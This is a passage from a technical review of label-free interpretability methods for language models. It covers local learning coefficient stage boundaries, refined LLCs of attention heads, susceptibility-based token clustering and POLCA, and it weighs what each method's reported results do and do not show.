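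*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes five periods in the training of a transformer on modular addition, based on how the attention heads coordinate and differentiate rather than on the LLC. These periods recur less well across runs. The pattern is clearest in one run, which ended with test accuracy down to 46%. Only one or two of four further runs had a similar late collapse, and the others recovered or kept their accuracy. The period boundaries come from the first run and were not fitted to the others. Smoothing cut the highest peak in the first run's measure of differentiation by about half, from 0.201 to about 0.10.

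Individual capabilities vary even more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. One test gave the model a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number. The paper recorded the first checkpoint at which the correct number became the model's top prediction. This checkpoint varied widely between seeds of the same size. Some of the smaller models never reached it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models reached it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

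This result can be consistent with the stable stages in the earlier experiment because the two experiments measured different things. The LLC stages reflect changes large enough to affect the average over all text, whereas Baherwani and colleagues tracked the answer to a single prompt. Even within the copying task, different prompts became solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads that mattered most for different prompts overlapped almost five times as much as expected by chance, so the models seem to reuse part of the same mechanism. Still, even someone with the label and a test for copying may find no single moment when a model "learns to copy".

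The name given to a stage in one training run doesn't necessarily apply to another run. Suppose a team works out what happened at step 20,000 of one run, then sees a similar plateau at the same step of a second run with a different seed. In the small models that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the team could probably reuse the name for an early stage. For a specific capability in a model like Pythia, the team would have to test again. Baherwani and colleagues studied only simple tasks and models below a billion parameters, so how much timing varies in larger models is an open question.

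### False alarms

A false alarm is a change in the signal when nothing of interest has happened in the model. False alarms are hard to prove. LM5 might be one, but failing to find a change in the model is weak evidence that there wasn't any. Someone who cares only about behaviour would call the gridworld agent's declining LLC a false alarm, but it is a correct detection for someone studying how the network represents its policy.

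Small networks with known solutions allow a cleaner test. An informal experiment, published only as a forum post, used a toy model that squeezes several rarely active features into two dimensions, so that they have to share space (called superposition). The number of dimensions that the weights effectively use was expected to jump from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of the 20 seeds showed the expected plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth got permanently stuck in a worse solution. The expected jump never happened in most runs, so the 25% figure is not a detection rate for the LLC. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run.

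Changing how often the features were active gave a more worrying result. At one setting, the network kept two features and dropped the rest, so no superposition formed and no transition occurred. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at the standard setting. This is evidence against treating every large movement in the LLC as a sign that a circuit is forming.

The post is weaker evidence against stage boundaries. Changing the data changes the loss and therefore the LLC, so the amounts of drift in the two settings are not directly comparable. Also, the stage rule detects plateaus, which are different from drift. The post is a reason to run this control more carefully, by training a model on data that produces no transition, applying the same boundary rule, and counting the boundaries. Without that count, nobody can say what share of the boundaries in a new model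 are likely to be false.

### Merged events

A single feature of the curve can also reflect two developments. Another forum post, written as a course project, describes a one-layer transformer that learned both addition and multiplication modulo 113. The experimenter varied the share of addition problems from 30% to 70% and tested the two operations separately. The model grokked them at different times, and the gap depended on the mix. The LLC rose while the model memorised its training problems, then went through a single decline that covered both operations, although the experimenter had expected a separate stage for each. More uneven mixes only made the decline start earlier.

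Training in the project was noisy, with large spikes in the loss, so a better experiment might reveal two steps. But the result is a little more credible because it contradicted what its author had hoped to find. It does not show that the LLC is insensitive to grokking. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for the LLC in quadratic networks, a simple class of model, and reports that LLC trajectories track the emergence of generalisation. The LLC curve may well reflect generalisation without separating two skills that the model learns to generalise at nearby times.

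One way to separate them might be to measure the LLC independently on addition and multiplication problems. Sorting the problems is easy in arithmetic, where the operation is written in the input, but in ordinary text, choosing the categories would reintroduce labels.

LM2 also combines three developments, so a single name for the stage leaves out at least two of them. During its 5,600 steps, the language model started using position, learned common phrases and formed the foundations of the induction circuit.

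### Missed events

The regression model went through several changes in LR2 that produced no stage boundary. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, its outputs shrank on inputs of unusual size, then recovered on the moderately unusual ones. As it began to learn from the first few examples in a sequence, it temporarily got worse at using the later ones, and at around step 23,000 it stopped getting better at using them. Hoogland and colleagues saw these changes only because they had designed tests for them, and they suggest that LR2 may contain further substages. They expect only large-scale developments, such as the beginning of in-context learning, to stand out as separate stages in the LLC.

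Rare behaviours are especially easy to miss because the estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by a constant, which is 21.7 for the language model. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and losing it would raise the loss on that token by 5. If the estimator's random walk destroyed the behaviour, the average loss would rise by 0.00005 and the estimate by only about 0.001. By comparison, the LLC changed by 1.77 over the whole of LM5, where the estimates were already too noisy to interpret. The exact LLC does not have this limitation in principle, because it uses an ever smaller tolerance, but researchers only have the estimate.

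Measures designed for a particular kind of data can reveal changes that averages such as the loss hide. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. At each checkpoint they had it generate text, split the text into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Across five seeds, they report a transition around steps 230 to 250. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

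The exact date is uncertain, because Hong and Hong also describe the model as still approaching the transition at step 300 and in the middle of it at step 350. Most of their statistics depend on the same division into correct and incorrect words, so they are not really independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than Hong and Hong suggest. The division is also a human label, because it assumes that text consists of words and that forming them is the achievement to watch for. Hong and Hong did not measure the LLC, so it is unknown whether a label-free signal would have shown the same change. Repeating their experiment with LLC estimates would test this and require few resources.

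### What an unnamed boundary is enough for

The most direct use of a boundary is to reduce how much of training a researcher has to examine. The language model had 5,000 saved checkpoints. Its four boundaries, together with the start and end of training, pick out six of them. The researcher can then compare neighbouring checkpoints among these six without first deciding what to look for.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the model at the start and end of each stage by finding the tokens whose predictions changed most. A computer can do this without a list of concepts. After LM1, the largest improvements included the second halves of words that the tokeniser splits in two, such as "ab/out". After LM2, they included words split into several pieces, such as "P/y/th/on". Over LM3 and LM4, the model got better at predicting the name "Dursley" after its first appearance in a text. A person still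 has to recognise the pattern in these examples, but the stage boundaries and the comparison narrow the search to a few passages.

A pair of checkpoints also allows causal tests. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a capability appeared and inserted them into the checkpoint just before. With patterns from 16 heads, the earlier model recovered most of the jump in performance, which shows that it had lacked the capability largely because it lacked those patterns. Researchers can run this test without knowing in advance what each head does, but they need a prompt with a known answer, both to find the right pair of checkpoints and to choose the heads. They could use a boundary in the LLC to find the pair instead, but they would still need some behaviour to measure.

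The earlier checkpoint may also contain a solution that the finished model has lost. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that some regression transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a standard general-purpose method, and later specialised in the particular tasks in their training data. They detected the switch by reducing the paths of several training runs to a few shared dimensions, and used the LLC to test whether the switch reflects a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. Someone who interpreted only the final model would not have found the general solution. Saving a checkpoint at every boundary is easy, and it lets researchers return to such a solution even if they identify it only after training has replaced it.

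## Locating modules without saying what they do

A boundary in the LLC curve shows when a network changed, but not which part. To look for the part, researchers estimate the refined LLC for a single component or on a chosen set of data. Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC and hoped that this kind of measurement might eventually replace detailed head-by-head analysis.

### Freezing the rest of the network

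Researchers estimate the refined LLC of an attention head by freezing every parameter outside that head and running the usual random walk on the head's own parameters. The result measures how precisely the head's weights must be set, given the rest of the network. If researchers compute the loss on different data, such as computer code, the estimate measures how precisely the weights must be set to predict code.

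The refined LLCs of a model's parts don't necessarily add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, the loss (*u* + *v*)² has an LLC of 1/2, but each parameter also has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is frozen, so the parts sum to 1. As with whole-model estimates, Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads by LLC more than the absolute values.

### How sixteen attention heads separated

Wang and colleagues studied the small language model whose stages LM1 to LM5 appear in the table above. It has two layers of eight heads each. The heads' refined LLC curves looked similar early in training and then diverged. Given only these curves, a standard clustering algorithm separated the two induction heads in the second layer from the other six heads in that layer.

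The names came from a separate procedure that didn't use the LLC. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program then checked whether each token fitted one of four patterns: induction, bracket matching, phrases with gaps and unbroken phrases. The researchers gave each head the label that explained the most tokens and inspected the examples by hand. Bracket matching explained 98% of the tokens for one head with that label, but only 23% for another. They counted two induction heads, two that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token, and eleven "multigram" heads, which mostly predict common phrases.

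The match between the clusters and these names is evidence because the ablations did not depend on the curves. But there were only eight curves per layer, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual statistical criteria did not work well. Someone who knows how many types of head to expect could easily favour that number. The match was also imperfect. With two clusters in the first layer, the algorithm grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. That head had attended mainly to spaces earlier in training, so its curve may have reflected a difference in history that the final label leaves out.

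As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random starting points and checked whether clusters from one training run could classify the heads in another. The clusters mostly carried over, but they misclassified a previous-token head in one run and failed to separate the current-token head in another. This suggests that a name given to a type of head in one model may be reusable in others, at least those with the same architecture and training data.

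Some of these runs had no LM3 stage, because the whole model's LLC never fell. This weakens the earlier finding that LM3 appeared in all five seeds. However, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run, so the curves for individual heads were more consistent than the curve for the whole model.

Simpler measurements gave some of the same information. At the end of training, ranking the heads by refined LLC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the effect of an ablation that replaces each head's output with its output on another text. The sum of curvatures also gave a similar order. The refined LLC was more useful for following heads over time, because its curves had clearer peaks and separated one of the induction heads better than either alternative.

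The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code, a category people had chosen beforehand. Ablation showed that this head mattered more for repeated sequences containing punctuation and special characters. Its refined LLC on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the other head's, and ablations confirmed that the two heads developed at different times.

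### The multigram circuit

Heads in the same cluster develop in similar ways, but they don't necessarily work together. The induction circuit combines a previous-token head in the first layer with an induction head in the second. Wang and colleagues clustered each layer separately, so no cluster could contain the whole circuit.

The researchers found a new circuit using a different method. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams.

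Wang and colleagues suggested that heads in different layers begin to coordinate on more complex multigrams around LM3. To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions, instead of the actual next tokens, as the target for the refined LLC. The estimate then measured how much each head's weights mattered for patterns a one-layer model can learn. These estimates were close to the ordinary ones at first, but fell relative to them from around LM3, especially for the multigram heads in the first layer. This was surprising because ablations indicated that these heads predicted multigrams throughout training.

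At step 8,500, ablating one of these heads hurt predictions of words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end of training, ablating it mainly hurt predictions of closing brackets and quotation marks, as did ablating a bracket-matching head in the second layer. To test whether the second-layer head depended on the first layer, Wang and colleagues averaged out the first-layer multigram heads and recorded the second-layer head's altered output. They then inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. On sentences with nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time they had predicted. On sentences with unnested brackets, it made little difference by the end of training.

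The geometry helped find this circuit by pointing to a group of heads and a period of training. The one-layer model was a particularly useful reference because nobody had to list the phrases it could predict. Wang and colleagues could also detect the coordination without labels by measuring from the weights how strongly the later heads read what the earlier ones write. But they started with a hypothesis about coordination, and only the ablations and the bracket sentences showed what the heads were coordinating on.

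### A circuit found without geometry

Ji and colleagues provide the strongest outside test of such measurements. They first used interventions alone to identify the circuit Pythia-1B uses to complete nested strings of four types of bracket. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

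Ji and colleagues ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model until most of its performance returned. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. Together, these encode the brackets, track which are open, find the type needed next, convert it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. As a check, they removed the directions that represent the open brackets from the outputs of the components that write them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed at around 60% when they removed the same number of random directions instead.

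Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which reflects average curvature. It is proportional to how far the model's predictions move, on average, when you nudge a component's parameters slightly in random directions. They measured a component's causal effect by how far the predictions moved when they set its output to zero.

They then tested whether the two quantities changed together from one checkpoint to the next, using a partial rank correlation that controls for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. A correlation of 1 means the changes always rank in the same order, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. The table gives the median across components for the Fisher trace and two other measures.

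| Geometric measure | With the component's own causal effect | With the median effect across the model | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 other components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The correlation of 0.51 between a component's Fisher trace and its causal effect is limited evidence that geometry can locate a developing circuit, because the trace follows the median effect across the model almost equally well. When Ji and colleagues paired the trace with the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component, the correlation was still 0.26. The trace does contain some local information, since for 82% of components it correlated better with the component's own effect than in the typical mismatched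 pairing. But a jump in one component's trace is better evidence that the model is changing than that this component is responsible. The correlation was also nearly as high outside the circuit as inside it, so it does not identify which components belong to the circuit.

The number of constrained directions is closer to the LLC as the theory defines it. It is more specific to each component, but it hardly tracks the growth of the components that make up the circuit, because a component can become more important without constraining more directions. Suppose a component outputs *s* times a parameter whose trained value is 1. The LLC is 1/2 whatever the value of *s*, but the effect of removing the component grows with *s*², so a tenfold increase in *s* makes that effect a hundred times larger. A search based on this measure could therefore miss a circuit that is growing stronger.

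The measure in the last row follows causal effects almost perfectly, but this is less impressive because the measure is closely related to ablation. It records how the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled up or down very slightly, while ablation scales the same output to zero. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation.

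Ablation is a simple method that can also find important components without labels. A computer removes each component in turn and records how much the predictions change, and nobody needs to know what the components do. The advantage of the geometric measures is that they don't require choosing a replacement for the missing output, a choice that can greatly affect the result. In one test, setting the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 1.78, while replacing them with their averages lowered it by only 0.14.

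### Ranking components at one checkpoint

Ji and colleagues compared the refined LLC estimates of all 144 components at the end of training with the components' causal effects. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads. A correlation of this size can produce a useful shortlist for further tests, but many components will still be ranked too high or too low.

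On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads it was slightly negative. Ji and colleagues measured both rankings on the same natural examples, so their not having identified a circuit for natural text cannot explain the drop. The sample had only 177 closing brackets, instead of 5,493. A shortlist that works on artificial strings may therefore be nearly useless for the text a developer cares about.

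The result also depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. In the main experiment, each nudge was proportional to the typical size of the weights it changed. When Ji and colleagues instead used nudges of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The natural-text figure comes from the same 177 brackets as the earlier value of 0.16, so the small sample cannot fully explain that low value. Neither choice of units requires a human concept, but without the ablation results, nobody would have known which ranking to trust.

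In the main experiment, the LLC estimates also ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The agreement with ablation therefore supports using curvature to find important components, but gives no separate support for using the finer degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from curvature. Shirodkar's results on networks trained with different optimisers suggested the same conclusion.

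### Whose change is it?

Even a real change in one component's geometry can come from elsewhere in the model. The Fisher trace depends on the component's own weights, on the inputs it receives from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues separated these influences by building hybrid models from two checkpoints. The weights of the component, the earlier layers and the later layers could each come from either checkpoint, which gives eight combinations. They then calculated how much each group of weights contributed to the change.

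Across 33 components, later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the change, earlier parts for 35% and the component's own weights for only 21%. The hybrids are somewhat artificial because parts from different checkpoints don't fit together perfectly. The Fisher traces fell for much of training but rose again late in the run. Changes in the inputs accounted for a median of 108% of this rise, while the components' own weights contributed −23%, so the weight changes in a typical component would have lowered its trace if nothing else had changed.

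This rise would correctly show that the component's weights now mattered more to the predictions, but the cause would be in earlier layers. A developer who saw it might instead conclude that the component itself was learning something and try to retrain or remove it. Freezing the rest of the network during the measurement doesn't prevent this problem, because the frozen part differs between checkpoints. Repeating the hybrid test for each suspicious component would help, and it needs no labels.

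### How far the sampler moved

Ji and colleagues restricted their main measurements to a region where the model's predictions barely changed, because the standard sampler did not stay there without a constraint. In tests on five components and the full model, under standard settings, the sampler moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and all of its walks ended outside the region. Most of the resulting LLC estimates were negative, because the walks had in effect trained the model further on the test examples.

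With the weaker settings that Ji and colleagues used in a separate survey of all components, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the loss of about 10.8 for a model that gives every token the same probability. At that distance from the trained weights, the sampler measures what happens when the network is destroyed, which has little to do with the loss landscape around those weights. A pull strong enough to keep the sampler close overwhelmed the influence of the loss and left little more than random jitter.

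Over training, the distant estimates still correlated at 0.46 with how easily a simple linear readout could recover the distance to the last unmatched bracket. But the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates could not show when the development happened. Anyone who claims to have located a module in a large model should therefore report how far the sampler moved and how the predictions changed. The correlation of 0.64 is more trustworthy on this count, because Ji and colleagues used a different sampler for it and kept the weights much closer to their trained values.

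The same failure may not have affected the small transformer. Under Wang and colleagues' settings, a weight that did not affect the loss could drift by about 0.07. How much that matters depends on the size of the weights, which is easy to check.

### Units that cross components

All of these experiments began with attention heads and MLPs, which the architecture defines. This avoids human concepts, but the network may not organise what it learns into the same parts. The definition of the refined LLC allows any set of parameters, so researchers could measure other parts. It is hard to know which ones to try, because Pythia-1B has 10,296 pairs of components and more than 10⁴³ possible groups of them.

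Examining components one at a time can miss a group whose members matter only together. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs *a* + *b* − *ab*, with both parameters at 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If *u* and *v* are small changes to the two parameters, the squared error is *u*²*v*². This stays at zero when only one parameter changes, so each has a refined LLC of zero, although together they have an LLC of 1/2.

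The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B behaved similarly. At step 32,000, removing all of them lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, out of about 3.55, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. During training, the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03). At the end of training, the LLC estimate for the whole group was 5.8% lower than the sum of the separate estimates, which suggests that the heads overlap, but Ji and colleagues already knew which heads to group.

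They also tried to detect cooperation between pairs of components. For each pair, they compared a geometric measure of interaction with the part of the joint ablation effect that the two separate ablations could not explain. The median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit, on three fresh batches of strings, and about 0.05 for 43 other pairs. The difference suggests that the geometry contains some information about cooperation, but too little to find the right pairs among thousands.

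A unit can also be smaller than a component. Ji and colleagues perturbed the weights of one late attention head and found that the part of its output change lying in three directions had 67% of the full effect on the predictions, compared with 3 or 4% for random sets of 94 directions. The head's refined LLC would combine what the head does in those three directions with everything else it does. Ji and colleagues found the three directions by starting from the four closing brackets, so this finer division depended on a label.

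Even when the network stays the same, the refined LLCs can depend on how we divide it into parts. Consider the loss (*y* + *x*²)², with both parameters at zero. If we freeze *y*, the loss becomes *x*⁴, so *x* has a refined LLC of 1/4. We can also describe the same model using *x* and *z* = *y* + *x*². The loss is then *z*², and if we freeze *z*, *x* has no effect, so its refined LLC is zero. The LLC of the whole model is 1/2 in both descriptions. Lau and colleagues' proof that changes of variables do not affect the LLC therefore applies to the whole model, but not to the refined LLCs of its parts.

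## Grouping data by how the model responds to it

The refined LLC gives one number per component, averaged over all the text in the sample. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a component's susceptibility to a token as how much that number would change if the token counted for slightly more. Researchers can then group tokens that produce similar responses across the network. A person can read these groups because they consist of text, unlike a plateau in a curve or a list of attention heads.

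### One number for each token and component

To estimate a susceptibility, researchers run the same random walk over one component's weights as for the refined LLC. At each point on the walk they record φ, the rise in the model's average loss since the start. They also record the loss ℓ on one token in its context, minus the average loss *L*. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*).

The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose a walk visits three points, where φ is 0, 1 and 2 and ℓ − *L* is 0, 3 and 6. The mean of the products is 5 and the product of the means is 3, so the covariance is 2 and the susceptibility is −2. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility is the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the token gains weight in the data.

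A negative value means that disturbing the component raises the loss on this token more than the average loss, which suggests that the component helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues take a positive value to mean that the component suppresses the token, but this is less certain because a positive value can also occur when disturbing the component leaves the token's loss unchanged. In that case, ℓ − *L* would fall as the average loss rose, so the susceptibility would be positive (0.67 in this example).

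Here is an invented example with two components and three tokens:

| Token | Head A | Head B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The second "Kerr" in "Anna Kerr … Anna Kerr" | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| The second "417" in "Route 417 … Route 417" | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| "to" in "in order to" | 0.7 | −1.5 |

Each row is a token's response vector. The first two vectors are 0.2 apart, while the third is about 3.5 from the first. A clustering algorithm would put "Kerr" and "417" together although they have no characters in common. A reader would notice that both tokens complete a repeated phrase, but the calculation didn't use that description.

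Real heads are much harder to tell apart. Baker and colleagues measured the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. A single pattern, in which all the heads of a layer respond alike, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly separated the starts of words from their endings. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from all the others, and did so in four separately trained models. This is a good check on the method but not an independent discovery of the circuit, because earlier work had identified those heads, and Baker and colleagues interpreted the pattern using six human-defined token categories, one of which was induction.

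The susceptibilities correlated very little with the tokens' losses or with the effects of ablation. They therefore contain something missing from those two measurements, which take less compute, and the induction result suggests that it isn't all noise.

### Why tokens predicted for similar reasons should group together

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect meaningful groups. It starts from a table of the probability of each possible next token in each context, with a column for every context and a row for every token. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, breaks this table into patterns called modes. Each mode links a weighted set of contexts to a weighted set of next tokens.

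Their toy example has three contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either is equally likely to follow the third. The factorisation gives two modes, one representing what the contexts share and the other contrasting capitalised words with new lines. The third context has no weight in the contrast mode because it doesn't distinguish between the two continuations.

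A token's response vector is then a sum over modes (strictly, over pairs of modes), minus a constant:

response to token = Σ (strength of the mode in the token) × (model's response to the mode) − constant.

The first factor depends only on the text and the second only on the model. If two tokens involve the same modes to the same degree, their vectors must be close. In this theory, "similar reasons" means similar statistical regularities in the text, which may not be the reasons a person would give.

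Two tokens can have similar vectors because the model doesn't respond to the difference between them, or because several different responses happen to cancel out. Similar vectors alone don't show which explanation is right. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, so we can't use the theory to identify the mode behind a particular cluster.

The derivation also doesn't depend on the loss landscape. It uses only the additivity of covariances, so it would hold equally well if the weights moved at random, with no tendency to reduce the loss. It therefore can't show whether the landscape helps, but Gordon and colleagues tested this experimentally.

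### The spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to look for structure that nobody had described. They measured susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens in context at four checkpoints of the same two-layer model, giving each token a vector of 16 numbers, one per attention head. They plotted the vectors with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a picture and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Distances between far-apart groups in the picture are unreliable.

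The result was a long, thin cloud of points, because the heads mostly respond alike. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction circuit forms, the cloud thickened as tokens that complete repeated phrases moved to one side. The share of these tokens' variance along the second main direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the change did not depend on the drawing method.

The other conspicuous change involved spaces, tabs and line breaks. By step 9,000 some of these tokens had separated from the cloud, and by the end of training they had rejoined it as a protruding "spacing fin". Wang and colleagues noticed the fin first and then asked what its tokens had in common. Most followed a run of other spacing tokens, and the runs tended to be longer towards the fin's outer edge, where some tokens followed hundreds of spaces.

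In this case researchers found a structure first and described it afterwards, as supporters of label-free methods had hoped. Labels did help them notice it. The researchers had coloured the points by eight categories, one of which was spacing, though none of them was for the number of spaces before a token. But the colours did not affect where the points lay, and an algorithm could have picked out the detached group at step 9,000 without them.

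Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but the evidence shows only that its response varies with the number of spaces. Another space is probably easy to predict after a long run of them, so the response might depend on how predictable the next token is instead of on a count. It would help to compare runs of equal length that differ in this predictability. Wang and colleagues say they do not have a complete account of the mechanism.

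The fin appeared in all four training runs but broke away and rejoined in only two. It is also a small part of the total variation. It isn't visible in a plot of the three largest directions, and each remaining direction accounts for about 0.3% of the variance or less. The tokeniser probably made the fin more prominent because it often splits off spaces as separate tokens.

### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

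Gordon and colleagues replaced the picture with a clustering algorithm and moved to a larger model, Pythia-14M. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 sources, including computer code, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems, for a total of 780,000. Each token had a vector of 32 numbers. They subtracted each vector's average to remove the response that all components share.

The algorithm links every token to its 45 nearest neighbours. It starts from a random token and explores outwards, looking for a set with many links inside and few leading out. The share of links that lead out, called conductance, is near 0 for an isolated group and near 1 for a random one. The algorithm rejects sets that are part of the dense middle of the data, removes what it has examined and starts again elsewhere.

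Grouping the data this way produced 510 clusters. Many of them separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fall into different clusters, as do opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters bring different tokens together, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters *h*, *u*, *y*, *o* and *w* used as variables after a multiplication sign.

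Gordon and colleagues call the clusters interpretable. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also checked whether 30 examples from each of twelve clusters fitted the cluster's theme. More than 90% fitted in seven of the clusters, and fewer than 75% in only one. The researchers drew some of the twelve clusters at random, and all of those scored above 90%, but they had picked others as illustrations. They also knew each cluster's theme before judging its examples. A stricter test would give someone a label and ask them to pick out the cluster's members from a mixture of examples.

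Even a good label may not match its cluster exactly. The cluster labelled "months and seasons" also contains years and the word "date". These count as errors under that label, but "parts of a date" might better describe what the model responds to.

To test whether the loss landscape matters, Gordon and colleagues repeated the measurement without the downhill push, so that the weights moved at random around the checkpoint. They found 288 clusters instead of 510, with an average of 567 tokens each instead of 976, and the clusters no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The landscape seems to help, but random disturbance alone recovers a good deal of structure and is worth including as a baseline in later studies.

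### Comparison with other features and larger models

Researchers often look for concepts in language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with such features in Pythia-70M, since none were available for Pythia-14M. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active, compared with the surrounding text, on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled tokens. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. Almost all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

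The matches show some agreement between two very different methods, but a match is weak evidence that they found the same pattern. One feature matches at least five clusters, including "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, "usepackage" in typesetting code and part of an email address. Another matches four clusters of the word "and", which confirms that "and" is a category for the larger model, but not that the four-way division is meaningful. The unmatched half isn't necessarily wrong, because features can overlap while each token belongs to only one cluster.

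Gordon and colleagues found that the 510 groups also held together in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups' conductance was significantly below 1 in every model, while random groups scored about 1. Since the groups came from the small model, this is a useful test on new measurements. It shows that the larger models also respond to these patterns in the text, though they might do so through different mechanisms.

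When the researchers ran the clustering from scratch on the larger models, however, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although we would expect a more capable model to distinguish more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to a larger number of modes may blur together. The first explanation is worth checking because Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling could move Pythia-1B's weights far from their trained values.

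### Grouping examples by when their loss changes

Researchers can also group data without susceptibilities, by tracking how the loss on each token changes during training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, start from the idea that many sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve. Splitting the loss by token reveals some of these improvements. But one token may depend on several skills, so they also split each change in loss by direction in parameter space.

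POLCA first finds the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature at successive checkpoints. For each token, it multiplies the slope of the token's loss along a direction by the distance the model's parameters moved along it during training. If the slope is −2 and the parameters move 0.1, that direction contributes −0.2 to the change in the token's loss. The method adds a correction for curvature, keeps a running total of the contributions over training, and clusters tokens whose totals follow similar curves.

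Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the tokens by digit position, but did not separate the digits that needed a carried 1. POLCA did:

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of all carries in that cluster | Clusters whose sharpest turn comes late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
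| Whole loss | 51.4% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79.2% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |

Most of the improvement in purity comes from splitting the loss by direction, whichever directions are used, since random ones already reach 90%. Curvature matters more for finding late changes, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call hidden breakthroughs. But their rule only finds where each curve turns most sharply. Even a fairly smooth curve has such a point, so the last column shows when the turns happen, not how sudden they are.

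Kangaslahti and colleagues also used the carrying skill to design POLCA. They chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this task, where they knew the right answer. So although POLCA can run without labels, they used labels to help design it.

They then applied similar settings to a model trained on Wikipedia. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech, and a cluster got a simple label if one or two tags covered 70% of it. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers refined the labels by reading the ten most typical examples. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another case, there were two groups of similar noun phrases, and one improved as the other got worse.

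POLCA needs many checkpoints, unlike susceptibilities, which need only one, but it shows both which tokens belong to each group and when the group improved. Researchers could therefore use POLCA to examine an unexplained stage such as LM5.

### What the text contributes

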